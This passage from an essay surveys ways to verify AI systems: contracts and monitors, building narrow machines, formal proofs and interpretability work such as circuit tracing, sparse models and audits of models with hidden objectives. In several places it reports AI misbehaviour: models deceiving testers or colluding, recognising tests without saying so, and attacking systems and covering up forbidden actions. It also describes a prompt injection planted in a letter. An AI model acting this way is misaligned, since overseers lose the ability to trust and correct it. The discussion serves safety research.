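*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that applies similar reasoning to cars, drones and robots. In its approach, the foundation model turns camera images into an explicit map of objects, their positions and the uncertainty about them. Engineers write a contract for each component, which states the assumptions about its input and the requirements for its output. The agenda advises them to verify the contracts, the exchange of information between components, and the parts simple enough for formal proof, rather than try to prove a whole foundation model correct.

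A monitor checks these conditions while the system operates. If a delivery drone can no longer detect where the ground is clear, for example, the monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller that makes the drone hover or abandon the landing. The advanced model can still plan most of the flight, but the monitor can override it.

Zheng and colleagues draw on existing work, including formal verification of a learned controller for emergency braking, but report no test of the complete approach. The map is probably the approach's weakest point, because if the model labels a pond as flat ground, the rest of the system can work correctly and still land in the water. They therefore call for engineers to verify the conversion from images to map as well, which is much harder than checking the map's format.

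### Building a "machine for X"

In Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025), Hollander proposes leaving the general-purpose model out of the finished product. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For most complex tasks, people would ask the AGI to "build and verify a machine-for-X" instead of asking it to do X. The machine would have a limited job and be unable to radically improve itself. AI systems and people would test it using scenarios and coverage maps, then write and criticise a safety case. People would decide whether to use it.

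For the clinic letters, a general model might write a program that includes a small, specially trained text reader. The hospital would verify and run that program, which would not have the general model's other abilities. The hospital could also read the code, apart from the text reader's weights, and look for functions it had not requested. The program would be less flexible than the general model, since the small text reader might fail on a letter that the larger model could handle.

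Hollander supports the proposal with a comparison to self-driving cars, not an experiment. He says it depends on the AI following the procedure and accepting a human veto, and on the systems that build, test and criticise the machine not colluding. He has no solution for an AI that deliberately deceives its testers. Some requests also don't correspond to a machine, and competition may tempt companies to skip part of the work.

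### Where the approach reaches its limits

An open-ended assistant has no narrow purpose from which to derive requirements. Its developer can write rules of conduct and test them, but the tests may concentrate on the easy cases. Hollander's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) examines the public tests for OpenAI's Model Spec. The general clause on whose instructions take priority has 47 test prompts, but there are none for a clause on when users implicitly let the model obey instructions in a tool's output, or for the two clauses on asking for confirmation before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it tests agents' behaviour internally, so the public tests don't show everything it checks.

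Companies that deploy an assistant also add their own instructions. Foretellix suggests that developers could verify their rules with a broad range of these instructions, or give each company a way to verify the rules and its instructions together. Foretellix warns that the first option could be restrictive and the second expensive.

The model inside an application can also change. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, points out that ordinary developers face this problem too, because an update to a software library can break their assumptions within hours or days. The IEC considers maintaining medical software as important as developing it, since many incidents are related to maintenance, including inappropriate updates. A new version of a model could change how it reads letters, and the hospital might find no mention of the change in the release notes.

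The hospital can insist on a fixed version until the provider withdraws it. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers may not have to reverify a whole system if a new component meets the same contracts. The hospital could keep its code checks, but it would have to repeat the sampling, preferably with new letters so that nobody tunes the tool to the old ones. If the provider changes the model without notice, the hospital depends on its weekly recheck.

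Adding a more general interface brings back much of the original problem. Suppose the hospital adds a chat box so that pharmacists can ask questions about a letter. They can type anything, so the hospital has to rely on the model to refuse unsuitable requests, whereas before, the code discarded any unsuitable output. If the hospital also connects the model to email and a command line, a malicious sentence in a letter could lead the model to use skills that nobody listed, and testers would have to search for those skills again.

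### Is safety a property of the model or of the application?

Even a perfectly limited hospital tool does not stop other people from misusing the same model elsewhere. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline can be ordinary, because the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused all such emails would also refuse much legitimate work.

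Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners that detect dangerous links. They make an exception for output that is harmful in itself, such as child sexual abuse material. They still support red-teaming, but want outside groups to lead it and use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

Safety engineers also judge risk by how and where a system is used. McDermid and colleagues observe that the same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home and in a factory. They add that attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of per cent of the time, whereas conventional safety targets may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. Whether the higher rate is acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

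Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of these points but objects to the general rule. Some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its setting, so O'Keefe thinks developers have to choose case by case.

O'Keefe's position seems better supported by the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted who could use the model at all, and it based that decision on the model's abilities before most possible applications existed. The case also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in one respect, because an exploit has legitimate uses, such as helping a browser company confirm that a flaw is serious, and the model may have no information about who is asking. How much harm an ability causes depends on the people and defences involved, but a developer has to measure the ability itself before making a decision that affects every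 application. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but they did so in 2024, before models could write working browser exploits in large numbers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), would specify an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't. Other people can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

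It would be easy to prove that the medicine reader's code accepts a record only if its quotations appear in the letter. To prove that the tool won't harm patients, the hospital would need a mathematical model of how doctors write, how pharmacists check lists and how patients respond to drugs. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to such a model, and that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model accurately enough. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, but this does not answer his objection.

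Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution, and that even a conditional guarantee would make its assumptions explicit. This argument is more convincing for a drone in a fenced field than for an assistant used by millions of people. The specification can also be wrong. In slides on specification bugs, Hollander (2025) notes that formal methods specialists already worry about incomplete specifications, but thinks the problem may be worse than they expect. Patients would still have been left on 30 mg of prednisolone even if the medicine reader had been proved to meet its original specification.

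## Could interpretability supply the missing design?

The hospital could write requirements for its medicine reader without knowing how the model inside it worked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn how a model works by studying the finished network. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that Elhage's group was partly motivated by the fact that makers and users routinely discover a model's capabilities years after training. If researchers could recover such source code, engineers could again check a model by reading it.

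### What a recovered design would have to do

A description of a network would have to meet four conditions before engineers could use it like the detailed design in the torque example:

- People can read it. An engineer understands "two fault readings set the torque to zero" in seconds, but nobody can read billions of weights.
- It is faithful, meaning that the network really works this way. A plausible story that fits the same outputs isn't enough.
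- It is complete enough for the claim. To show that the car cuts torque after a fault, engineers need to read one function. To show that nothing in the software can exceed the rated torque, they need to read all of it.
- It predicts behaviour that nobody has tested. From the design, an engineer can work out that one noisy reading will leave the torque unchanged, without running anything.

### Tracing one answer through a network

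A single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) finds features by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position in the text at a time, and training penalizes it for using many features at once. For a small language model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at each token. Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model whose parts people can label.

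They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position to another.
2. Substitute the features for the MLPs, and add a correction for whatever they fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 1.5.
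4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Strengthen or suppress features in the original model, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these strengthen a feature for saying "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already begins with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to direct attention, which their method doesn't explain.

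The graph is readable, and the experiments in step 5 mostly agreed with such graphs, but it is far from complete. Without the correction in step 2, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text may be higher. The correction makes the outputs match exactly, but only by adding back the part the researchers can't explain.

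Each graph also describes only one prompt, so a tester who wants to find an unknown ability still has to think of a prompt that uses it. The researchers also tried to read the connections between features without any prompt. This worked for adding small numbers, but interference between features often made the connections harder to interpret than the graphs.

### Training a network that people can read

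In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged performance on that task, which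 is good evidence that the model used them.

One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. A complete description of how the circuit does this task therefore does not explain what the other 32 connections do.

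The best evidence that interpretability can predict a model's behavior comes from a circuit for closing brackets. A list nested inside another needs two closing brackets instead of one. To detect nesting, the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.1, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the list is correctly classified as nested. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model should get the answer wrong.

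Gao and colleagues found that the real model did fail on long nested lists. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model treat a flat list as nested. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so a test derived from a description of one network was useful for others.

The researchers had picked tasks that looked simple, and each of the three circuits they studied closely still took about a day of a researcher's time to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an explanation of their own, which is not true of an ordinary model.

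Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way. They also consider it infeasible to interpret an existing frontier model fully. They did connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, and changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's answer. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important subject, such as deception, and using the result in a safety case. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

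### Proving how accurate a network is

Interpretability has come closest to verification with a proof about a very small network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention layer and no MLPs, and on average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

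The requirement is exact and there are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so researchers can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every one. That becomes impossible for larger networks and longer inputs, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Each proof consists of a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this kind, the true accuracy is at least b. Other people can check the argument and repeat the calculation.

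To shorten the proof, the researchers used what they had learned about how the networks work. A network gives each number about 3.44 times as much attention as it gives the whole number just below, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention each receives. If the input is 10, 20, 49 and 50, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the output is 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

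From the structure of such networks, Gross and colleagues proved that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on a corresponding mixed input. This removes most of the cases. For still shorter proofs, they grouped cases together and assumed the worst about whatever they had not calculated:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
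|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the inputs with much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two uneven quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Grouped inputs, with a crude approximation of one minor component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the lower figures reflect weaker proofs. A typical network would meet a 99% accuracy requirement, but only the first proof could show that. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a short proof is a sound but incomplete oracle, because it never accepts a bad network but rejects many good ones.

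The guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, so a proof can test how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites two later papers that use them, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Every approximation leaves a small error. Ten errors of up to 1 unit each, in random directions, typically add up to about 3 units, but a proof has to allow for 10. When the researchers approximated each of several multiplied matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation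 of why such errors cancel out. A frontier model has many more layers in which errors could accumulate. Also, nobody has a requirement as exact as "return the largest number" for most of what a frontier model does.

### Auditing games

A partial description may be enough if it helps developers find something hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it, using methods that included interpretability, tests of behaviour and a search of the training data.

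*AuditBench* (2026) turns this kind of game into a benchmark with 56 models, each with an implanted behaviour that it was trained not to disclose. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools, so researchers could compare how much each tool helped. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had other models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools that did well by themselves did not help the agent, perhaps because it could not use their results well. Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, so a good result on one kind of model may not hold for another.

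A newer method has done better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description. Agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

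The training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. A description could therefore read well and still mislead, so the researchers confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods. Auditing games have the same limitation as planted abilities, because people designed the hidden behaviours and know what counts as finding them.

### Comparing a model before and after training

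When engineers change a tested product, they usually examine the change first. Researchers can similarly use a crosscoder to examine how tuning changed a model. A crosscoder represents the internal activity of the original and tuned models with one shared set of features. If a feature contributes strongly to the tuned model's activity but hardly at all to the original's, training has probably added or strengthened it. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses this method to compare a base model with versions tuned by reinforcement learning or on example answers.

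*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare models from different developers, such as a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba. The researchers collected 100 million matching pairs of activity patterns from the models' middle layers, then strengthened or weakened features that seemed relevant to behaviour to see their effects. This method could reveal an unexpected difference without anyone having to propose a task that would expose it, although the middle layers sampled may not contain every difference.

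Small changes are harder to detect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, because existing ones are not sensitive enough to the subtle shifts this training causes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights.

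Both works support the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a network already contains. Comparing the two versions would therefore reveal little about an ability both inherited from pretraining. It could also miss the importance of a small adjustment that makes an existing ability much easier to use.

With access to the training data, researchers can sometimes trace a change in a model's behaviour to its source. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models' data and code, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used them to predict changes in behaviour and trace unwanted ones to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains from training. A similar analysis could help Anthropic find out where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from, instead of inferring it. Outsiders could not do the same for most frontier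 models without their training data.

### As built and as intended

Even a perfect description of a network would only record what the network is, whereas a design specifies what it should be. After a building is finished, a surveyor can make as-built drawings, which record where the walls actually are. If a wall is in the wrong place, accurate as-built drawings will show it there, so checking the building against them won't reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the drawings with the architect's plans or with a rule, such as the minimum width of a fire escape.

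The same applies to the bracket circuit. According to the description, the model averages its signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. It is still doing that when it fails on a long list, so it conforms to the description. The failure counts as a fault only because Python's rules require another closing bracket. If the model had not behaved as described, Gao and colleagues would have corrected the description, not the model, whereas in verification a mismatch counts against the product.

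Gross and colleagues could prove something useful because they had both a description of the networks and a requirement to check them against. The description made the proof shorter, but the requirement to return the largest number came from outside it. Developers with a similar description of a frontier model would still need a norm, such as a clause in a constitution or a list of unacceptable harms. The description might show how the model writes browser exploits without settling whether it should be able to.

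An as-built description would still be valuable, because engineers can read it to find functions nobody asked for, like the leftover laboratory routine in the torque example. With a readable list of a model's mechanisms, engineers could ask why each one was there. They would be searching the model itself instead of the tasks that testers think of.

Descriptions can also help testers decide where to look. A tester who knows that the bracket circuit takes an average will try long lists, whereas someone choosing lists at random might use only short ones. Even an incomplete description can help this way, and testers can check whether it did by running the test.

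Interpretability could help most with claims that an ability is absent, but these claims also need the most complete description of the model. Mahran's limit on what an evaluator can learn from behaviour does not apply to internal evidence that captures everything relevant, but present methods fall well short of that. If researchers find no feature for synthesising a poison among the millions they have extracted, the ability may lie in the part of the model their features fail to reproduce, or it may have no feature of its own. If Mythos Preview's exploits come from general improvements, as Anthropic thinks, a complete list of its mechanisms might contain coding and reasoning skills and nothing labelled "exploit". A reader would still have to work out what those skills could do together.

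Evidence from inside a model can already disprove some claims that it lacks a capability. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A tester might have taken the models' lower scores on questions about hacking as evidence that the knowledge was gone.

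### How close is a full description?

Amodei's optimistic 2025 essay set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but a tool could do that without producing anything like a full design.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a bolder argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In the 2023 project on automatic explanations that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons had been interpretable. Cammarata thinks researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that better tools and newer models have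 removed much of the apparent disorder.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. The percentages depend on how weak a response researchers count and what they regard as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that this idea particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about possibly acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

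Goodfire also found, according to testingthewaters's summary, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises its loss by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters finds the work well reasoned but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. For safety, even a 2.9% rise is large, because it could hide many rare abilities. If the original loss is 2.0, the rise is 0.058, about 1,300 times the change that came from learning multiplication in the earlier example. Labels for individual neurons also don't explain how thousands of them work together on a long task.

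Some of the field's leading figures are more sceptical. In January 2025 more than 20 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues), a list of what remained unsolved. The group included Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who have both since described a change of direction.

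In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of AGI and measures progress by results on concrete tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Lindsey's team had altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. This could help testers see how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it did not supply a design.

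Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how neural networks work, but over the past year it has put more effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The new priorities are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise.

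Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent needs than with a finding that full understanding is impossible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity while it runs. Developers can use such a monitor before anyone has a complete description of the model, but they have to decide which kinds of activity should raise an alarm.
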